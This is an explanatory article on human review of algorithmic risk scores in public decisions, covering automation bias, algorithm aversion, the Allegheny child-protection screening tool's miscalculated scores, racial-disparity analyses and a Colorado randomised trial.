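# Human review of AI recommendations in high-stakes public decisions

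## Why a person reviews an AI recommendation, and how review fails

In human review of AI recommendations, software produces a score, a label or advice about somebody's case, and an official decides what to do with it. Child-protection hotlines, criminal courts, job centres, police forces, benefit offices and hospitals have all adopted versions of this arrangement. The software ranges from short weighted checklists to statistical models trained on old case files and, lately, language models that write their advice in sentences. Its output is a *recommendation* if a person has the formal power to accept or reject it before it takes effect. That person is the *reviewer*, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*.

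Governments often require a human reviewer by law, as a safeguard. Whether the reviewer works as a safeguard in practice is an empirical question. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system, and a person can be present without reducing them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that people cannot reliably do what the oversight rules ask of them. Part of the problem is that "review" covers two different jobs.

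### Two jobs under one name

In a hypothetical case, a neighbour calls a child-protection hotline about a family, and software uses public records to give the household a risk score from 1 to 20. The call worker reads the score and decides whether to send an investigator.

In one version of the story the score comes out at 4. The database query for the parents' history failed and returned zeros, so the software treated a family with five earlier referrals as a family with none. The score is wrong even on the data that its designers meant it to use. A call worker who opens the file and notices the five referrals can put it right, which is *error-catching*. (Something close to this happened at a working hotline in Pennsylvania, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reported.)

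In the other version, every query works and the score is 17, largely because the records list an adult with convictions for violence at the address. He moved out last week, which the caller mentions but no database shows yet, so the score reflects the records but not the current household. A worker who takes the man's departure into account makes a *local adjustment* using *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer has and the system lacks.

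An engineer could have caught the zeros with an automatic check, probably more dependably than a tired call worker, so each improvement to the software weakens the argument for using reviewers to catch errors. The argument for local adjustment holds even when the system is very good, because no amount of work on the existing data would show that the man left last week. But that argument fails if the reviewer has only the same data as the system.

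The system and the official can also differ when no fact is missing, because the system predicts one outcome and the official has to weigh others. The Pennsylvania tool estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home or referred to the hotline again. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this risk is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. Available resources and whether the family was investigated recently also matter, so a call worker may trust the score completely and still decide against it.

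*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes homelessness caseworkers whose official rule gives scarce housing to the most vulnerable household, but whose superiors often judge them on how many households stay housed. The most vulnerable household may not be the one that would gain most from the housing. The paper's model compares two households at a time and assumes that how much each would gain is independent of how vulnerable it is. It follows from this assumption, rather than from data, that the rule picks the household with less to gain half the time. A caseworker who overrides the rule to house the one with more to gain disagrees with the rule's aim, and better predictions or more complete records would not settle that disagreement. Changing a recommendation to suit the aims of a case is also local adjustment, but missing facts don't justify it. It is justified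 only if someone has given the caseworker authority to choose between the aims.

### Broken legs and crowded offices

The argument for letting a person overrule a formula is much older than today's software. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave its best-known version in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would disregard that prediction after learning that the professor had broken his leg.

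Meehl's concession was far narrower than the view of Gordon Allport, a psychologist he quoted. Allport held that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl's example was a broken leg, which is a plain fact with a near-certain effect on whether someone goes to the cinema, and is too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula. A professor sounding a bit tired on the telephone would be a much weaker reason to override the formula. In most of the studies Meehl had collected, the formulas did as well as the clinicians or better.

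If the call worker could be sure that the violent man had left the home, she would have good reason to override the AI's recommendation. But she usually hears this from the caller or the mother, and a man who left last week may return within days.

Meehl was writing about forecasts, but public officials also hand out benefits and punishments. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the standard account of why they keep room for judgement when they do this. Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are the teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and clerks who deal with citizens face to face and have substantial discretion over what happens to them. He gave three reasons why that discretion persists even though managers keep trying to reduce it. The first is that some situations are too complicated to reduce to a set of instructions. The second is that others call for a response to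 the person involved, since the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. The third is that discretion supports the workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, which helps to make the welfare state legitimate whether or not the decisions are good.

Lipsky's own cases include both good and bad uses of discretion. For a time, doctors in American veterans' hospitals could treat only inpatients, with an exception for people awaiting admission. They used the exception to treat patients who needed care but not a bed, few of whom were ever admitted. In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its projects, under which applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants coached them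 on how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid other people's files. Both groups overrode a rule because of what they knew about the person in front of them, and both presumably thought they were doing right by their clients.

Workload also affects review. Officials with huge caseloads can't treat each case individually, even if they were trained to, so they fall back on routines. Lipsky, describing offices that ran on paper, counts "rubberstamping" applications among these routines. A ready-made score makes rubberstamping even easier for an overworked official.

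### What the person has and the system lacks

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, put all this into a compact notation. Let $Y$ be the outcome of interest, such as a new offence or a failure to appear in court. The software works from recorded characteristics $X$, such as age, charges and criminal history, and its prediction is

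$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X).$$

The judge has $X$ as well, plus unrecorded facts $U$, plus noise $\varepsilon$, meaning cues that are vivid but tell one little or nothing about $Y$:

$$\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ also differ, because software applies the same $f$ every time, while a judge may weigh identical facts differently from one day to the next. The final decision $D$ is distinct from both because judges also consider deterrence and retribution, which creates the mismatch of aims.

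Human review is meant to achieve *complementarity*, in which the person and the system together decide better than either would alone. The person would supply $U$, and the software would reduce noise. This result isn't guaranteed, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a tool can predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice.

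$U$ and $\varepsilon$ can reach a judge through the same observations. The review's examples of unrecorded facts ($U$) include expressions of remorse, and its examples of noise ($\varepsilon$) include demeanour, but judges infer remorse from demeanour. The two can therefore feel exactly alike to a judge, and only a comparison of many decisions with their outcomes could show which of them a given judge has been responding to.

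### How good a reviewer has to be

For a yes/no decision one can work out when review pays. Suppose the recommendation is right in a share $p$ of cases. The reviewer reverses a share $a$ of the wrong recommendations and a share $b$ of the right ones. Reversing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always gives the right one, so accuracy after review is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Without review it is $p$. Review helps, then, only if

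$$(1-p)a > pb.$$

If a system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 wrong recommendations and 900 correct ones. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones fixes 50 decisions. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns more than 50 of the correct ones, review causes more errors than it prevents. The share of correct recommendations wrongly overturned, $b$, must therefore stay below about 5.6%. At 99% accuracy, the system makes only 10 errors. If the reviewer catches five of them, review adds errors overall once the reviewer overturns more than five of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 0.5%.

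| System right in | Highest tolerable $b$ if the reviewer catches a quarter of errors | … half of errors | … nine-tenths of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 16.7% | 33.3% | 60% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

In other words, more than half of all overrides have to be corrections. An agency can check this without knowing $a$ or $b$ by sampling overrides and counting how many were right, if it has a reliable way to tell.

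A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also rejects more good recommendations, so $a$ and $b$ rise together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses reviewers using signal detection theory, a standard way of studying how people tell a signal from background noise. It separates two factors, how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and how readily they accept advice of either kind. Readier acceptance improves results where the system is more accurate than the person, which can hold even for people who are poor at telling good advice from bad, but it can make results worse where the person is more accurate.

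The inequality gives every mistake equal weight, which no child-protection office would do. If correcting an error does ten times as much good as spoiling a sound recommendation does harm, the tolerable $b$ at 99% accuracy rises from 0.5% to about 5%. It also helps to calculate $b$ separately for flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose the software flags 100 families in a thousand, 60 of them correctly, and misses 10 families who need a visit among the other 900. Overall it is right 95% of the time. If a reviewer corrects half the false alarms, the reviewer can wrongly dismiss up to a third of the correctly flagged families before review does more harm than good by the simple count, though an agency would be unlikely to accept that count. Among the 900 unflagged families, a reviewer who catches half the misses can wrongly overturn only about 0.6% of the correct recommendations. Checking flagged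 cases is a different task from checking unflagged ones, and a reviewer might be good at one and very bad at the other.

Overrides are also scarcer than the formula implies. In the model of Pokharel and colleagues, a caseworker has a fixed number of overrides for a given period, so it makes sense to use one only when the gain exceeds the value of saving it for a later case. In records from St Louis, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had just moved out of it. Override rates also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, which may only reflect staffing and intake schedules. Either way, the number of overrides partly depends on an office's capacity, so it is an imperfect measure of how often staff think the recommendation is wrong.

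These figures depend on whether "right" means right on the record or right once $U$ is included. If the software is wrong on its own data in 20 of the thousand cases, and an unrecorded fact reverses the correct answer in 80 more where the recommendation fits the record, the system is 98% accurate measured against the records but 90% accurate measured against the world. A reviewer who works only from the file might catch 10 of the 20 errors, and could then wrongly overturn about 1.1% of the 900 sound recommendations before review lowered overall accuracy. For a reviewer who has spoken to the family and also catches half of the 80, the limit is 5.6%. A reviewer can therefore correct many errors even when a system is almost faultless on its records, as long as the reviewer has a way to learn what the records lack.

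An auditor who checks decisions against the same records will therefore mark every good local adjustment as a mistake. Researchers who compare judges with algorithms face a related difficulty, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the omitted payoff problem. A judge who jails a low-risk person may have misjudged the risk or may have been pursuing retribution, and researchers can't tell which from the decision alone.

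### Following too much, rejecting too much

*Automation bias* means following a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. It produces *omission errors*, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

The classic demonstration, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, used a rough imitation of a cockpit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported it to the aviation trade, and Skitka's account in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the design most fully. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced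 the events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of a hundred events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students who had only the instruments missed 3% of the same events. When the monitor gave a false instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the screen. One student resisted all six false instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

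People who cite the experiment tend to leave out that the monitor improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for those without it. But the monitor itself was right on 88 of the hundred events, so the students added almost nothing to it, even though they had gauges that were always correct. The result is a very weak example of complementarity.

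The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and a child-protection worker has more at stake. But experience alone does not seem to prevent automation bias. Aviation Today also described simulator trials in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then stated on a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member, ordering participants to verify each instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" made no difference. Explicitly teaching participants about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not change omission errors. The result for a second crew member gives agencies reason to doubt that requiring a second signature would reduce automation bias.

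The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject recommendations that are better than their own judgement, often after seeing the system err. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people will knowingly give up accuracy for some control over an algorithm's output, and that giving them a little control reduces the aversion. They also suggest that the two failures tend to occur in different kinds of task. Research on automation bias comes mostly from diagnostic tasks, such as reading instruments or scans, where somebody could in principle know the truth at the time. Aversion appears more in forecasts of sales or students' grades, where even the best possible system will sometimes be visibly wrong. Some of this pattern may only reflect what researchers chose to study. But it does fit the courts, where judges forecast what defendants will do, and where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi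 found no sign of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed.

Aversion can do more harm than automation bias. Automation bias pushes $a$ in the inequality towards zero, and a reviewer who accepts everything leaves the system's accuracy unchanged while adding a salary and some false reassurance. Aversion raises $b$, and when the system is right 99% of the time, even mild aversion makes decisions worse than they would be with no review.

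*Selective adherence*, which is harder to spot than either, means following a recommendation more readily when it matches a stereotype or prior belief. The same official is then credulous about recommendations for one group and sceptical about those for another. Averages can hide this completely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office handles a thousand cases from each of two groups, using a system that is right 90% of the time. Its reviewers catch half of the errors in both groups, but they wrongly reverse 1% of the sound recommendations in the first group and 9% in the second. Review then produces 41 more right decisions for the first group and 31 fewer for the second. The office can truthfully report that its reviewers improved decisions overall, because the net gain is 10.

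## A child-abuse hotline that showed its staff wrong scores

The failed database query happened at the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has about 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the hotline's staff have used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide which families to investigate. For well over a year, the tool showed them wrong scores for some families without their knowing. Researchers later obtained the scores the tool should have shown, which gives us an unusually good record of how working officials respond to miscalculated recommendations.

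### How the tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any call that alleges abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. Most calls allege neglect or something else short of abuse, and the staff decide whether to investigate those. A call worker has about half an hour to take down the caller's account, look up the household in the county's data warehouse, and recommend for or against an investigation. The warehouse can hold hundreds of items on a family, including earlier referrals, criminal records, public benefits, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

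The tool condenses those records into one number. The developers started with nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014 and about 800 recorded characteristics, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The first version, which staff used until November 2018, contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years if the county did investigate. Each model scored each child from 1 to 20, with 5% of cases at each score, and the screen showed only the highest score. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for removal, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the worker saw 15. Scores on a single scale of this kind would average 10.5, but showing only the highest raises the average. *Heterogeneity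 in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports an average of about 13.

A removal score of 18 or more for any child made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still decide against investigating and record the reasons. Below 18, the staff saw a number on a coloured thermometer and were free to decide either way.

The score summarises what the county already knows about the people involved, and takes little or no account of the new allegation. One call worker complained that this was true "even if it says, 'Dad killed Mom in front of the kids.'" Because staff take the calls, they therefore know something about every case that the score does not fully reflect.

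### What the fault did

As in the earlier hypothetical case, some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The wrong ones were usually too low, and across all referrals the average score shown was about a point below the average correct score. Cheng and Chouldechova say the county fixed the fault in February 2019, but other researchers who used the county's data say December 2017.

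The fault created a natural experiment, in which circumstances determined which families had wrong scores, because researchers could not ethically have shown hotline staff wrong scores on purpose. Suppose staff see a score of 13 for two groups of families, but the second group should have scored 19. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both groups equally often, so a higher rate for the second group would mean they were using something other than the score.

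De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison for 11,802 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% of referrals for which the tool showed no score.

The researchers first checked whether staff were ignoring the tool, in which case wrong scores would have made no difference, and found that they were not. After the launch, the county still investigated about 45% of referrals, probably because it didn't have enough staff to investigate more, but it chose different ones. Among referrals that the corrected tool would have marked mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

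### Low scores and false flags

Staff coped well with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the rest. When a referral should have been marked for mandatory investigation, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They avoided most of the omission errors that automation bias would have produced here, as it did among Skitka's students.

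That second finding is a little odd, because if the tool caused the rise from 58% to 71%, referrals whose high scores staff never saw should have benefited less. Perhaps the fault erased the most information from the longest files, and staff would have acted on those families anyway.

Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the referrals that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, somewhat less than the 66% they investigated of all referrals shown as mandatory. Below the top band, they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones. A later regression analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight automation bias in the flagged cases, meaning some commission errors, but confirmed that staff avoided omission errors when the score was too low.

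The difference may come from the kind of mistake the software made. A file full of earlier referrals contradicts a low score, but a score that is too high is harder to recognize from the file. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, so a query that lost the benefits records could have raised some scores. Few people who read that a family receives food assistance would conclude that its score is too high.

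The figures for mandatory flags also show how hard it is to judge overrides by the software's own standard. Staff rejected 43% of the false flags and 34% of all flags. Most of those rejections were corrections only if more than about 40% of the flags were false, which is unlikely because the fault mostly pushed scores down. If every rejection of a correctly calculated 19 counts as a mistake, overriding the flags did more harm than good, but some of those rejections must have been sensible.

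*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case from the researchers' visits to the hotline in 2021. A judge had told the county to look into a family after their child appeared at a juvenile probation hearing. The family had used public mental-health services more than fifty times, and the score was 20, the maximum. The call worker wanted to drop the referral because the child was already locked up, so a home visit would protect nobody. The score may have summarized the records correctly, but the worker was adjusting for the circumstances of this case.

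### Why the staff could catch the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the corrected score as their benchmark. This is the score the software should have shown, and it may itself be wrong about the child. They did find some support for this benchmark from outside the software. Among investigated families with shown scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators who make that decision never see the score, so they cannot have been following it. But they do visit the family and can read its history, and nobody made the same check on the families that staff decided not to investigate.

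The pattern also does not show that anyone noticed a wrong score, and Cheng and Chouldechova state that the call workers were unaware of the fault. A worker who read the file, formed a view and barely glanced at the number would produce the same result as one who thought the number looked suspicious. The difference does not matter to the child, but it matters to the county, because its staff made up for the fault in thousands of individual decisions and any doubts they had did not lead to a repair.

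The conditions also made wrong scores easier to notice. The queries failed only when supplying data to the tool, so workers could still see the correct records on their other screens. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, call workers wrote down a recommendation before running the tool, so they had their own view to compare with the score. Many had also learned the job before the score was introduced. A reviewer who saw only a score, or a score and a summary drawn from the same broken query, would have had much less to check it against.

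De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that an explanation of each score could have either helped staff or misled them. A screen that listed "earlier referrals: 0" might have exposed the fault in the first week, or it might have persuaded busy workers that they did not need to open the file. Allegheny County DHS cites interviews in which call workers did not know what data went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different entries to find out. Some also felt pressure to agree with the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

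### Staff who never worked without the score

If experienced call workers caught errors because they had learned to read files unaided, staff should catch fewer errors as those workers retire. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for evidence of this in the county's referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior call workers, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, with 16 juniors who had started after it and 49 temporary staff.

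Junior staff followed the score more closely. Senior staff investigated more families at almost every score, even after controlling for the type of allegation, the children's ages, the supervisor and the month. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, which might explain part of the gap, although the two groups' cases had nearly the same average score.

Closer agreement with the score need not mean worse decisions, and Cheng and Chouldechova say they cannot tell from their data which group decided better. Their findings on the wrong scores are mildly reassuring. Staff of all kinds investigated more often when the score was too low, and there was no evidence that experience affected how well they made up for the error. But the senior group had only 11 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The juniors had also joined an office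 full of colleagues who could work without the tool, and workers often discussed difficult cases with each other. An office where nobody knows how to work without it might do worse. Whether advice erodes existing skills is a separate question, which researchers have studied in clinicians.

### Two comparisons on race

About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but around half of its referrals involve a Black child. Critics feared that a tool built on criminal records, benefit claims and earlier referrals would widen the racial gap in investigations. Two groups of researchers have studied this and seem at first to disagree about whether the staff or the software narrowed the gap.

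Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared what the staff did with what the tool would have done alone. The county has never let the tool decide, so they assumed it would have every child with a score of 15 or more investigated, the band that the screen labelled high risk. They concluded that staff had reduced the racial disparity. The county then sent them data with fewer mistakes in identifying individual children, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated their results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives their corrected figures. The rows for thresholds other than 15 are calculated from their counts of children in each risk band.

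| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, from 10 up | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Score alone, from 15 up | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the score, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The threshold of 15 was chosen partly because it would produce about as many investigations as the staff did, but on the corrected data it would mean investigating 58% of children, well above the actual rate. It also gives the widest gap of the three. Still, the staff's gap is smaller than the tool's under every rule in the table, so the main finding does not depend on this choice.

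The original paper had also reported that the score alone was more accurate than the staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the new data, the staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. All four figures are close to a coin toss, partly because the measure of accuracy is poor. It counts an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and investigating a family can affect both outcomes.

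In interviews, most call workers said they were not trying to reduce racial disparities. They thought the tool gave families too high a score if they had a long history with public agencies, and for every family, they discounted records they considered old or irrelevant. One worker said that "somebody who was in prison 10 years ago" had nothing to do with the present (quoted in GroupLens, 2022). Black families in the county tend to have longer histories with these agencies, so discounting such records narrows the racial disparity. Some workers did consider race deliberately, because they believed callers report Black families too readily. These are the workers' own accounts, and the study did not test whether the discounted records were uninformative.

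*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) dismisses the comparison with the score alone as "purely theoretical", since nobody proposed to remove the staff. It instead compares staff who had the tool with staff who did not, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, roughly half, although that estimate is less certain. The paper discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county.

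Both findings can be true, because one compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with staff alone. An example with partly invented figures shows how a score with an 18-point racial gap can narrow the gap in staff decisions. Suppose 68 of every 100 Black families and 50 of every 100 white families score high. Before the tool is introduced, staff investigate 60% of the Black families who would score high, 50% of the white families who would, and 30% of everyone else. They therefore investigate about 50 Black families and 40 white families, a gap of 10 points. With the tool, they investigate 60% of high-scoring families of both races and still 30% of everyone else. The number of white families investigated rises to 45, and the gap halves to about 5 points. The score leads staff to treat similar records more alike, but because they can depart from it, most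 of its 18-point gap does not carry over into their decisions.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' results fit this account. The gap fell most, by 6.0 points or 65%, at scores of 18 to 20, where the software usually made investigation the default. Call workers also became more alike, with fewer whose decisions differed sharply by race. So part of the improvement came from restricting staff discretion in the top band, even though discretion was what allowed staff to do better than the score alone.

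Other studies do disagree over the before-and-after comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues' regression analysis, which covers a shorter period, found that the tool had no significant effect on disparities. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show a fall of less than a point, but do not adjust for changes in the cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues have many more referrals and control for the type of allegation, but their result assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Their year-by-year estimates show that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, with a lasting reduction only among high-scoring referrals. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in Colorado, provides some support, since access to a score reduced disparities there among low-risk children. The evidence that staff with the tool produce a smaller gap than the tool alone is stronger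 than the evidence that they produce a smaller gap than they did before the tool was introduced.

A smaller gap could also come from worse decisions, for instance if staff stopped investigating Black children who needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted referrals that staff turned down and that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. In the top band, however, the mandatory flag led to more investigations that ended without a child entering foster care. Foster care is an imperfect measure, because a child whom nobody visits is less likely to be removed, however bad things are at home. Even so, decisions probably improved for both groups after the tool arrived, although these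 figures don't show how much the score contributed and how much the staff's overrides did.

### The tool in its current form

The county still uses the tool. As of October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement. The developers have rebuilt the tool several times. It now predicts only a child's removal from home, because a high score for repeat calls could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Since late 2018 it has used birth records and no longer uses public benefits data.

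The tool also presents its recommendations differently now. In the version that Allegheny County DHS described in 2024, staff see no number for the clearest cases. A score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 appears as a "high-risk protocol", with a default of investigation. A score of 1 to 12 in a household where every child is at least seven appears as a "low-risk protocol", with a default of no investigation. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

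De-Arteaga and colleagues' evidence that staff catch wrong scores comes entirely from the period before the low-risk default existed, so it is less reassuring about the current system. The fault mostly made scores too low, and in 2017 a low score was only a number, which a worker could disregard without overriding anything. If the same queries failed today, some families with long histories would appear under a low-risk label, with the decision not to visit them already filled in.

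## Two randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

De-Arteaga and colleagues could check how Allegheny hotline staff responded to wrong scores, but not whether giving staff scores at all made children safer. Testing that takes a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly select the families whose scores staff can see. The two groups of families are then alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from either the scores or chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce it. Two such trials have found benefits for children. In Colorado, staff who could see the scores did not investigate high-scoring families any more often than before. In Northampton County, staff shifted foster care and services towards the children with the highest scores.

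### A score that left out the allegation

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe the Colorado trial in *Better Together?*. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of the state's largest counties. Teams of social workers there, usually four to six people, meet on weekday mornings to review new referrals. One person reads out the allegation, others look up records, and another types notes. The team must decide unanimously whether to send an investigator, and it sends one in about 30% of cases.

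The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. The chance was less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection, which the staff could look up. The model did not use the new allegation. In the earlier notation for judges, the score summarised part of $X$, the recorded facts, and the allegation was part of $U$, the facts that only the staff had.

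The county's staff knew this and had helped to design the tool. Their training included cases in which they should not go by the score. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and scores 1. A family with a long history may score 20, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

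Households were randomly assigned to one of two groups. Teams could open the risk score for households in one group, while the screen showed no score for those in the other. Children were placed in the same group as their mother and stayed in it if the family was reported again. Consulting the score was voluntary, and managers did not monitor it. Teams recorded a score in 73% of the decisions where one was available, but actual use was probably higher because they may have viewed some scores without recording them.

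### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to follow 4,681 children, starting 30 days after the referral. Hospital visits for injuries such as a broken arm, unlike the foster-care figures from Allegheny, do not depend on whether the agency acts. They counted these visits and combined them with other warning signs, such as avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, in a "harm index".

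In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the score reduced injury visits by 21%. If the score had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time ($p = 0.068$). The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$).

In a January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries. They used hospital outcomes only for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, because children reported later had only a few months of records before the trial ended, after which staff could see everyone's scores. That reason is sensible, but they had not planned the restriction in advance. The newer figure covers all the children, so it is safer to quote, although including the children reported later may dilute a real effect.

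Some of the checks are reassuring. Similar numbers of children in each group went to hospital for any reason, so families with a score do not seem to have become afraid of doctors. In 11% of the cases where a score should have been available, the team tried to open it and found nothing, and those children did no better than the control group. This suggests that the benefit came from seeing the score rather than just from being in the group meant to have one.

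Other checks show that the result depends heavily on a small number of children. Access to the score prevented about two thirds of the cases in the worst 1% of the harm index, but that 1% is only 47 of the 4,681 children. When Grimon and Mills recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the effect shrank and could easily have been due to chance. A randomisation error also moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group partway through the trial. On the most pessimistic assumption about those children, the estimated fall in injuries is about a seventh smaller and its $p$-value rises to 0.125. The trial makes it likely that the score helped, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

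The staff achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. An earlier analysis had found a change in how investigations varied with the score, but it disappeared once the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody opened the tool. So the staff must have been choosing differently among children with similar scores, which would be local adjustment.

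Randomisation allows a direct test of this, because both groups of children faced the same average risk before staff acted. Staff decided against investigating 3,266 children. Among these, the children whose scores staff could see later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, than the children whose scores staff could not see. Investigations cannot explain the difference, because neither group had been investigated at that point. The most likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at recognising which children could safely go without an investigation, though the 0.06 estimate, too, is only marginally significant ($p$ between 0.05 and 0.1).

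Investigators found an injury on 11% of the children chosen for investigation by teams with the score, compared with 6% of those chosen by teams without it. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams with the score also chose more of those who had been in hospital with signs of harm in the previous six months, even though the teams had no access to medical records.

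### How a summary of the past could help with the present

According to *Better Together?*, a score based on old records makes people better at judging things that are not in those records because it lets them give those things more attention. Suppose a referral concerns three children and two adults, with nine earlier reports between them. Without a score, a team has to read the reports to work out whether the family has a serious history. With a score of 17, the team can quickly see that it does. The team will still look at the history, but it can spend more of the discussion on what the caller has just said, such as whether this is a new kind of incident or the same complaint as last spring, which of the children it concerns, and who has custody of them now. The answers may show that a family with a high score does not need a visit this time, or that a family with a modest score does.

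Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this in the notes that teams typed during their meetings. They trained a topic model (software that sorts texts into subjects by similarity of wording) on the notes from about 11,000 referrals, and it produced 131 topics. They then tried to predict from a meeting's topics whether the team could see a score. Given notes from one meeting with a visible score and one without, this method would identify which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the discussions had changed only slightly.

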